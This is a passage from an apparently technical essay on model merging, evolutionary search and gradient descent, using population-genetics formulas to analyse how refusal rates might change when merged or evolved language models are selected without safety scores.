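Suppose every new model is an equal merge of two models drawn at random from the previous generation. The average of two independent draws has half the variance of a single draw, so the variance of the parameters halves in every generation. After ten generations, about a thousandth of it remains. The four candidates in the earlier example had refusal rates with a standard deviation of 11 points. If refusal were linear in the parameters, ten generations of merging would reduce that to about a third of a point.

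Selection then has almost nothing left to act on. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* compares this with an objection that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. If offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage, and it would disappear before selection could make it common. Inheritance through separate genes avoids this problem, but weight averaging brings it back. An equal merge of N ingredients shrinks a change that only one of them carries to 1/N of its size.

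The loss of spread also limits the gap. In the second-order formula, the first round of random pairing has an expected gap of −¼ tr(HΣ), half the gap from merging the whole population at once. Each later round adds half as much as the round before. If the curvature stays constant, the rounds add up to −½ tr(HΣ), the same gap as the single merge. Repeated averaging therefore does not keep making a population less safe unless something restores the spread.

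Mutation is one way to restore the spread. If random changes add a variance of m in each generation, the variance V settles at 2m, where V = V/2 + m. Selection can then continue, but each generation's merges also have a new gap.

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, observed the loss of variety in language models when they evolved an archive of 15 merges from a maths specialist and a web-shopping specialist. With an ordinary genetic algorithm, the archive collapsed onto a single solution. Their method, M2N2, limits the total reward for each test question and divides it among the models that answer correctly. A model that solves questions the others miss therefore receives more reward and is more likely to survive. M2N2 kept more variety and reached an average score of 63.5 on the two tasks, compared with 60.1 for the genetic algorithm.

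This protects only the kinds of variety that the test questions measure. M2N2 would give a model in the archive no credit for reliably refusing harmful requests unless the questions included such requests. But selection doesn't always destroy an unscored ability. In a separate experiment, Abrantes and colleagues evolved an image generator using only Japanese captions. The final model still understood English, and it produced more similar images from matching Japanese and English captions than any of its ingredients did.

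*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) reports that repeated merging improves models at first, but then progress stalls. The paper proposes a measure of how closely two models are related, which developers can use to choose less closely related models to merge or to decide when to stop.

Researchers disagree about whether random mutation is useful for language models. Abrantes and colleagues left it out because they consider it ineffective in large models. Zhang and colleagues added small random changes to adapters for a two-billion-parameter model, and removing this step lowered scores by an average of 4.7% on three tests. Removing the merging step lowered them by 3.7%, while replacing selection with random choice lowered them by 14.7%. Most of that system's improvement thus depended on choosing among models, so a safety evaluation of the merging step alone would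 miss the larger influence.

### When training restores the spread

Further training restores differences much more effectively than random noise does, but it can make repeated merging harmful. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* describes three lines of models descended from one 1.5-billion-parameter base model. Over six generations, each line learned six skills in a different order, with some practice on earlier skills to prevent forgetting. Lines that never merged finished with average accuracy of about 80%. Lines that had to merge with another line in every generation kept up for three generations, then fell from 65% to 27%.

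A likely explanation for this collapse is that each merge had a negative gap in accuracy, and the damage accumulated once training could no longer repair it. Loss of spread can't explain the collapse, because training kept creating new differences. The lines also learned conflicting answer formats, such as "yes/no" and "1/2" for the same type of question. These conflicts made individual merges worse, but introducing them earlier or later did not change when the collapse began. Its timing followed the number of generations, but the experiment couldn't show whether this was due to the adapters' age or the number of skills they held, because the two rose together.

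Two changes to the merging rule helped. Rejecting merges that scored worse than a line's unmerged parent gave a final accuracy of 79%. Merging each line with its own ancestor from three generations earlier gave 66%, probably because the ancestor used the same answer formats. Selection, which replaced the weakest line with a copy of the strongest after every generation, raised accuracy early but made little difference by the end.

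A separate experiment in the same paper suggests a check that might also work for refusals. Across 39 pairs of specialists, merges tended to lose more accuracy when the two models disagreed on more answers, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between the models' parameters had no detectable relation to the accuracy loss. Models can also disagree about which requests to refuse, and a developer can count those disagreements before merging. Nobody has yet tested whether the count predicts a gap in refusals.

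### Safety in evolved populations

There is very little evidence about how safety changes in these populations, and no published study appears to have tracked refusals over several generations of merging in a population selected only for other skills. Zhang and colleagues used 12 datasets covering skills such as mathematics, coding and translation, and none of them tests refusals. Abrantes and colleagues scored their language models only on mathematics and web shopping, and the six-generation experiment measured only task accuracy. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolve merged models together with the tasks that test them, and their main benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

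*EvoPref* reports safety results, but its search selected adapters partly for safety. Guo and colleagues evolved a population of 32 adapters over 50 generations. About a third of the new adapters came from averaging two parents, one of them from an archive that preserved variety. On 500 adversarial prompts, the evolved adapters gave safe answers 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.5% to 90.0% for four standard training methods. The adapter chosen for safety reached 93.8%.

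These results show that a population can evolve without becoming less safe when safety is part of the score. They may be somewhat optimistic, because versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard, judged the answers both during selection and in the 500-prompt test. On HarmBench, which played no part in selection, the safest adapter still gave 91.2% safe answers, compared with 86.4% for one of the standard methods. But the study doesn't compare the safety of merged adapters with that of their parents, so it doesn't measure the gap between them. It also doesn't report what happened to safety without the archive, although removing the archive did reduce the range of prompts that the population handled well.

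The closest evidence on what happens when the score leaves out safety comes from training rather than merging. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) let three chat models improve themselves on generated problems, with rewards only for solving them. Within 500 training steps, refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. The paper calls this evolution, but each run updated a single model by gradient descent, without a population. This result is a reason to measure refusals in evolved populations, but it can't predict how far refusal rates would fall.

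Measuring changes in refusals would not require a new kind of experiment. Dai and colleagues already filter out candidates whose answers are incoherent, and a similar filter could remove candidates that refuse too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones. To find out why refusals change, a developer would also need to test the discarded candidates. The effect of selection is the difference between the average refusal rate of all candidates and that of the selected ones, weighted by their shares in the next merge. Any further change after the merge is the gap between the merged model's behavior and the average of its ingredients.

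## Where the population comparison fails for models trained by gradient descent

Most merges involve no selection. A developer trains a few ingredients by gradient descent, averages them once and releases the result. The formula for the gap still applies because it requires only parameter values, their mixing weights and a nonlinear score, so it would hold equally well for ingredients picked at random. Averaging a nonlinear function is therefore the only idea from population biology that carries over to merging without conditions.

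The equation for how the mean strategy moves describes selection, but gradient descent changes a group of models in a different way.

### Two ways to move an average

Selection never alters a member of the population. It only makes some members more common and others rarer. If fitness is minus the training loss L, so that models with a lower loss leave more copies, the mean moves at the rate

du/dt = Cov(θ, −L(θ))

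Gradient descent leaves the shares alone and alters the members. At each step, a model moves downhill in proportion to the slope of the loss at its own parameters. If time is measured so that the step size drops out, the mean of the group moves at

du/dt = −E[L′(θ)]

The Price equation has one term for selection, the covariance between fitness and a trait, and another for changes within each member, such as those made by gradient descent. If nobody copies or discards any models, they all have the same fitness, so the covariance is zero and all the change is in the second term. Selection has no effect on a group of identical models, but gradient descent moves every model by the same amount, so the mean moves by that amount too.

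Spread still affects gradient descent, because the average slope is also the average of a nonlinear function. Expanding it around the mean gives

−E[L′(θ)] ≈ −L′(u) − ½σ²L‴(u)

This is the familiar correction for averaging, with the third derivative in place of the second. The third derivative measures how the curvature changes from place to place, and constant curvature doesn't shift the mean of a gradient-trained group.

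The table shows two models with loss L = θ⁴ and equal mixing weights as they get closer together around a mean of 1.

| Models at | Spread | Slope at the mean | Average slope | Movement by selection | Movement by selection, divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 7 | −1.25 | −5 |
| 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.0625 | 4 | 4.75 | −0.27 | −4.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | undefined |

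Gradient descent moves the mean of the first pair at a rate of −7, of which the third-derivative term contributes −3. Halving the deviations from the mean changes the rate to −4.75, close to the −4 of a single model at the mean. Under selection, the same halving changes the rate from −1.25 to −0.27, and the rate approaches zero as the deviations shrink further.

As a result, the order of training and merging affects the final model. With a step size of 0.01, one training step moves the first pair to 0.495 and 1.365, which merge to 0.93. Merging first and then taking the same step moves the merged model from 1 to 0.96. The order makes no difference if the loss is quadratic.

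### The same drift inside a single training run

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) found that the third-derivative term affects the training of real networks, although the spread they studied is over time within one run, not across models. On a quadratic loss with curvature S, a step of size η multiplies a model's distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than the last. With a step size of 0.01, this happens once the curvature passes 200. Training often reaches this threshold, and the model starts to oscillate but usually doesn't diverge.

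The average slope over the bounces equals the slope at their centre plus ½σ² times the slope of the sharpness, where σ² is the variance of the bounces and sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction. The extra term pushes the model towards less sharp regions, where the bouncing dies down. Cohen and colleagues used this to predict the smoothed path of training for several kinds of network, and the prediction stayed close to the real path. They trained on all the data at every step. Developers of large language models don't do this, but other researchers have observed similar dynamics with small batches.

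This also matters for averaging checkpoints from one run, since their average is near the centre of the bounces. By the gap formula, the loss at the centre is about σ²/η below the checkpoints' average loss at the threshold. But the drift lowers only the curvature of the training loss, and the refusal rate may curve quite differently over the same parameters.

The comparison has a more basic problem for merged experts, because the ingredients don't share a loss. Suppose expert A has the loss (θ − 2)², expert B has (θ + 2)², and both start at zero. Gradient descent takes A to 2 and B to −2, so their mean stays at zero while their spread grows from zero to 4. Selection could not produce this spread, because it can't create differences among identical models. There is also no single fitness curve that applies to both experts.

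### Where selection and gradient descent agree

There is one kind of population for which the two processes give the same answer. If strategies follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

Cov(v, G) = σ²E[G′(v)]

The slope of a bell curve p(v) with mean u and variance σ² is p′(v) = −(v − u)p(v)/σ². The covariance of v and G(v) is the integral of (v − u)G(v)p(v), so it equals −σ² times the integral of G(v)p′(v). Integration by parts turns this into σ² times the average slope of G. Selection on a normal population therefore moves the mean as gradient descent would, with σ² as the step size.

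For the loss θ⁴, selection would move the mean of a normal population with mean 1 and variance 0.25 at a rate of −1.75, but it moves the mean of a two-model population with the same mean and variance at only −1.25. The rates differ because the third-derivative term in selection depends on the fourth central moment, which is three times as large for a normal distribution as for two equally weighted points with the same variance. Merges typically combine between two and a dozen models, so there is no reason to expect the models to be normally distributed.

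Evolution strategies are training methods that create the bell curve deliberately. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use one on all the parameters of billion-parameter language models. At every step, they made 30 copies of the model and added fresh, normally distributed noise to each copy's parameters. They scored the copies, then moved the original model by the average of the noise, weighted by how far each copy's reward was above or below the mean. On an arithmetic puzzle, this raised the average accuracy of seven models by 36 points, compared with 18 to 21 points for two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods.

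*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as updating the population's mean, while the developer chooses its variance. Dividing the mean's movement under selection by the variance then estimates the average slope. For small noise, that average is the slope at the mean plus the same third-derivative term as for a group of gradient-trained models. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update converges to the ordinary gradient if the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of parameters grows.

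Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the broadest case that selection and learning are close. Frank starts from the Price equation and writes the change in parameters as

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is a slope of performance, and the metric sets how far a given force moves each parameter. For selection, the force is the slope of the line that best fits the members' fitnesses, and the metric is the covariance matrix of the traits. Gradient descent uses only the step size as its metric, while Newton's method, a faster way to find an optimum, uses the inverse of the curvature. Bias includes momentum, which keeps many training algorithms moving in their recent direction.

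The table for θ⁴ partly supports this view. Selection's force is its movement divided by the spread, which goes from −5 to −4.25 as the models get closer, and approaches the slope at the mean. For nearly identical models, selection is gradient descent with a tiny step size. But the two cases differ in the size of the metric, because selection uses up the variation it needs to keep moving, as Frank notes, while a developer can set the step size to anything. Frank also calls the law a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. The law can describe any change in refusals after the fact, but it doesn't predict whether selection and gradient descent would change them equally.

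The match can also break down when the noise isn't normally distributed. To save memory, Sarkar and colleagues build each noise matrix from thin random matrices, often a single column times a single row. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove that this gives the exact gradient on quadratic functions, but they also construct a function on which the update pushes the model away from a true optimum. Their example uses large noise and was chosen to produce this failure. The method still works well in practice.

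### Similar scores, very different parameters

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks in turn. The two methods reached broadly similar accuracy, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction almost perpendicular to GRPO's.

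Hoy and colleagues explain most of that distance as a random walk. Where a change in the parameters doesn't affect the reward, gradient descent has no slope to follow and stays where it is. The evolution strategy keeps adding weighted noise, which after T steps should take the parameters a distance of about

α√(Td/N)

where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters and N the number of noisy copies. For their first task, α was 0.00075, T was 100, N was 30 and d was about four billion, which gives 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks the formula gives 173.2, against a measured 173.0. Nothing about the tasks or the rewards appears in the formula.

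Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless gene spreads because it is next to a useful one. Most of the noise in a high-scoring copy is irrelevant to its score, but the update includes all of it. This could matter for safety. Refusals don't affect a reward for solving puzzles, so the drift could change them without changing the reward.

Evidence on side effects is mixed, and none of these comparisons tested refusals. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, scores on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, scores rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Earlier, when Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers, the evolution strategy changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did. It also never produced short strings of nonsense symbols, as GRPO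 sometimes did when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes a loss of earlier skills to the large parameter changes, though it tracked only one such skill. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute that loss to overfitting instead. They found that a small subset of larger changes produced the gains, that the rest had very little effect, and that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. Hoy and colleagues' runs of 300 steps damaged earlier skills much more than runs of 100 steps did, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because drift and overfitting both grow with the number of steps.

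Hoy and colleagues also averaged the two kinds of model at three mixing weights. Accuracy stayed near or above the ingredient average, even though the ingredients were far apart. The gap formula allows for this, since even a large distance in directions without curvature adds nothing to the gap. But those directions were flat for the four tasks tested and may not be flat for refusals.

### What happens to the spread

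Biological models of how spread changes don't help with a single merge, because the ingredients are already trained and a developer can measure the distances between them. The spread does change over repeated rounds of training and merging, but the equation for selection applies only if selection is taking place.

For a normally distributed group, the two rates of change are

selection: dσ²/dt = −σ⁴E[L″]

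gradient descent: dσ²/dt = −2σ²E[L″]

Selection and gradient descent both reduce variance in a bowl-shaped region of the loss and increase it near the top of a hill, but selection slows down as the variance shrinks. With the loss ½θ² and an initial variance of 1, selection leaves a variance of 0.17 after five units of time, while gradient descent leaves 0.00005. Random batches, different training data and different losses counteract this shrinkage by pushing gradient-trained models apart.

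In evolutionary methods, the developer's rules control the spread. Qiu and colleagues used noise of a fixed size. In the search that scored adapters partly on harmlessness, Guo and colleagues adjusted the size of the mutations every ten generations. They increased it by a fifth if more than 20% of the new adapters improved on their parents, and reduced it by about 5% if fewer did.

Reinforcement learning includes a process similar to selection, but it acts on answers instead of models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt, just as selection has no effect on a population without variation.

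This process can also reduce the variety of answers it has to select from. Ba and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 sampled answers was correct. In the easier of their two training setups, GRPO models did worse than the untrained base on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, even though GRPO usually improved the accuracy of single answers. Models trained with an evolution strategy did better than the base on all of these measures, averaged over the tests. The same limit would apply to refusals, because GRPO can't reward a model for refusing a certain kind of request if the model never does so during training.

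### When a model's score depends on the others

In Vincent and Brown's models, an individual's fitness can depend on its own strategy and on the population's size and mean strategy. Karev keeps this feature in the general equations, though the worked examples don't use it.

Trees competing for light are a simple case. Suppose a tree of height v, in a forest with mean height u, has fitness 2(v − u) − v². It gains fitness by being taller than its neighbours and loses fitness as its own height increases. When all the trees are the same height and shorter than 1, each would do better by being slightly taller. A forest that starts at height 0 therefore rises to height 1, where no tree is taller than its neighbours and each tree's fitness has fallen from 0 to −1. Following the gradient of the forest's average fitness would have kept the trees at height 0.

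A model's refusal rate on a fixed set of 400 prompts does not depend on which other models exist, so this part of the theory does not apply to an ordinary merge.

Subtracting the group's mean from every model's reward leaves the covariance between parameters and reward unchanged, so scoring models relative to that mean is not an exception. Kaya and Hashemi use a similar fact to halve the number of evaluations per random direction. Sarkar and colleagues' released method scores two copies of the model for each direction, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi score only one and compare it with the mean of the other directions' scores, which leaves the expected update the same. Given equal training time, their version did significantly better in 11 of 14 tests and significantly worse in none.

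Models really do depend on one another when they compete. Under M2N2's shared rewards, for example, a skill is worth less when other models have it too. When adapters are otherwise equally ranked, Guo and colleagues' search favours those with unusual scores, so whether an adapter survives depends on its neighbours. In self-play, a model's reward depends on its opponent. If each model's gradient is calculated with the opponent held fixed, the calculation matches Vincent and Brown's, and the models can end up in the trees' predicament.

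Rewards from training against an adaptive attacker are a poor baseline for a merged model. Suppose the attacker concentrates on whichever trick works most often against a group of models. A model that resists that trick will score well, but its score will fall if the attacker switches to another. To measure the gap between the merged model and the average of its ingredients, a developer has to test them all against the same fixed set of attacks.

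### Inheritance and the single jump

Individuals in Karev's model pass on their strategies unchanged, while a merged model's weights are an average of its ingredients' weights. Sexual reproduction is also a poor match, because siblings differ (each receives a random half of each parent's genes), while plain averaging of the same ingredients with the same mixing weights always produces the same model. DARE is closer to biology in this respect because it drops changes at random.

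Even when two parents behave identically, their merged model can behave differently. Guo and colleagues evolved adapters that change each weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, B and A. They combine two adapters by averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately, giving one parent a random share between 0.3 and 0.7. If each matrix is a single number, one parent could have B = 1 and A = 1, and the other B = −1 and A = −1. Both change the weight by exactly 1, but an equal average has B = 0 and A = 0 and changes nothing. Unequal shares within that range preserve at most 16% of the change. For the equal average, the gap formula gives the exact gap, −1.

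Real adapters are unlikely to be such perfect mirror images, but these started from separate random values, so some mismatch is possible. A developer who expects traits to pass from parent to offspring could easily miss it. The effect of recombination on a model depends on how its parameters work together, and genetics is little help in predicting that effect.

The equations for selection also describe how a population's mean changes over time, whereas a merge creates the average model in one step. The models in a sweep between two ingredients are not stages of such a change, so the model with a share of 0.3 is not an earlier version of the one with a share of 0.5. Questions about whether the mean will settle at a peak, and how quickly, therefore don't apply to a single merge. A merge also lacks a protection that populations have. A terrible mean strategy does no harm in a population where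 no individual has it, but merging turns the mean into an actual model.

Ba and colleagues faced this jump when looking for conditions under which evolution strategies improve reasoning. They first considered a random mixture of the noisy copies that favours those with higher rewards. As the Price equation implies, its success rate exceeds the copies' average by N times the covariance between a copy's weight in the mixture and its success. But training produces a single new model, so their result assumes that this model's success rates are close enough to the mixture's, which in merging terms means assuming that the gap is small.

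### Alternating training with averaging

Some training methods average parameters many times. In local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD), several workers start from the same model, and each trains a copy on its own random batches of data. After a set number of steps, they average their parameters and continue from the average. If they average after every step, the result is the same as ordinary training on their combined batch. With more steps between averages, the copies can move further apart.

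*Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) traces the effect of this spread to the third derivative of the loss. Each of K workers sees only 1/K of the combined batch, so its steps are noisier and its parameters move further from the path of lowest loss. This movement adds a drift towards flatter regions. The drift remains after averaging because all the workers share it, while much of the random movement cancels out because it differs between them.

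Ordinary SGD has some of this drift already. Near a set of minima, Gu and colleagues find that local SGD multiplies it in each direction by

1 + (K − 1)ψ

where ψ rises from 0 to 1 as the step size, the number of steps between averages or the curvature increases. If the product of those three numbers is one half, ψ is about 0.37, and eight workers make the drift 3.6 times as strong. With very long intervals it would approach eight times as strong, though the theory becomes less accurate as the intervals grow.

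The measured benefits were small. At the best step size for ordinary training, local SGD raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with 750 steps between averages, and by 0.3 points on ImageNet, with 26 steps between averages. Local SGD helped only when the step size was small and training was long enough, and it did worse with too many steps between averages. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Gu and colleagues present the link between stronger drift and better accuracy as a hypothesis.

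Local SGD resembles an evolving population in that the workers' models diverge and are then blended. But no worker is more likely than another to contribute to the next round, so there is no selection, and each averaging step makes the models identical again. The workers also learn from the same data, whereas in the six-generation experiment where repeated merging ruined accuracy, each line of models learned different skills between merges.

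The gap formula applies to every averaging step, but the gaps can't be added up over the whole run, because training after each average can repair some of the damage and also cause other changes. Training is most likely to repair behaviour that its data covers. If the data includes no harmful requests, small drops in how often the model refuses them could build up from round to round without raising the training loss. A developer can check for this by testing the workers' models just before an average, the averaged model just after it, and the workers' models again at the end of the next round.
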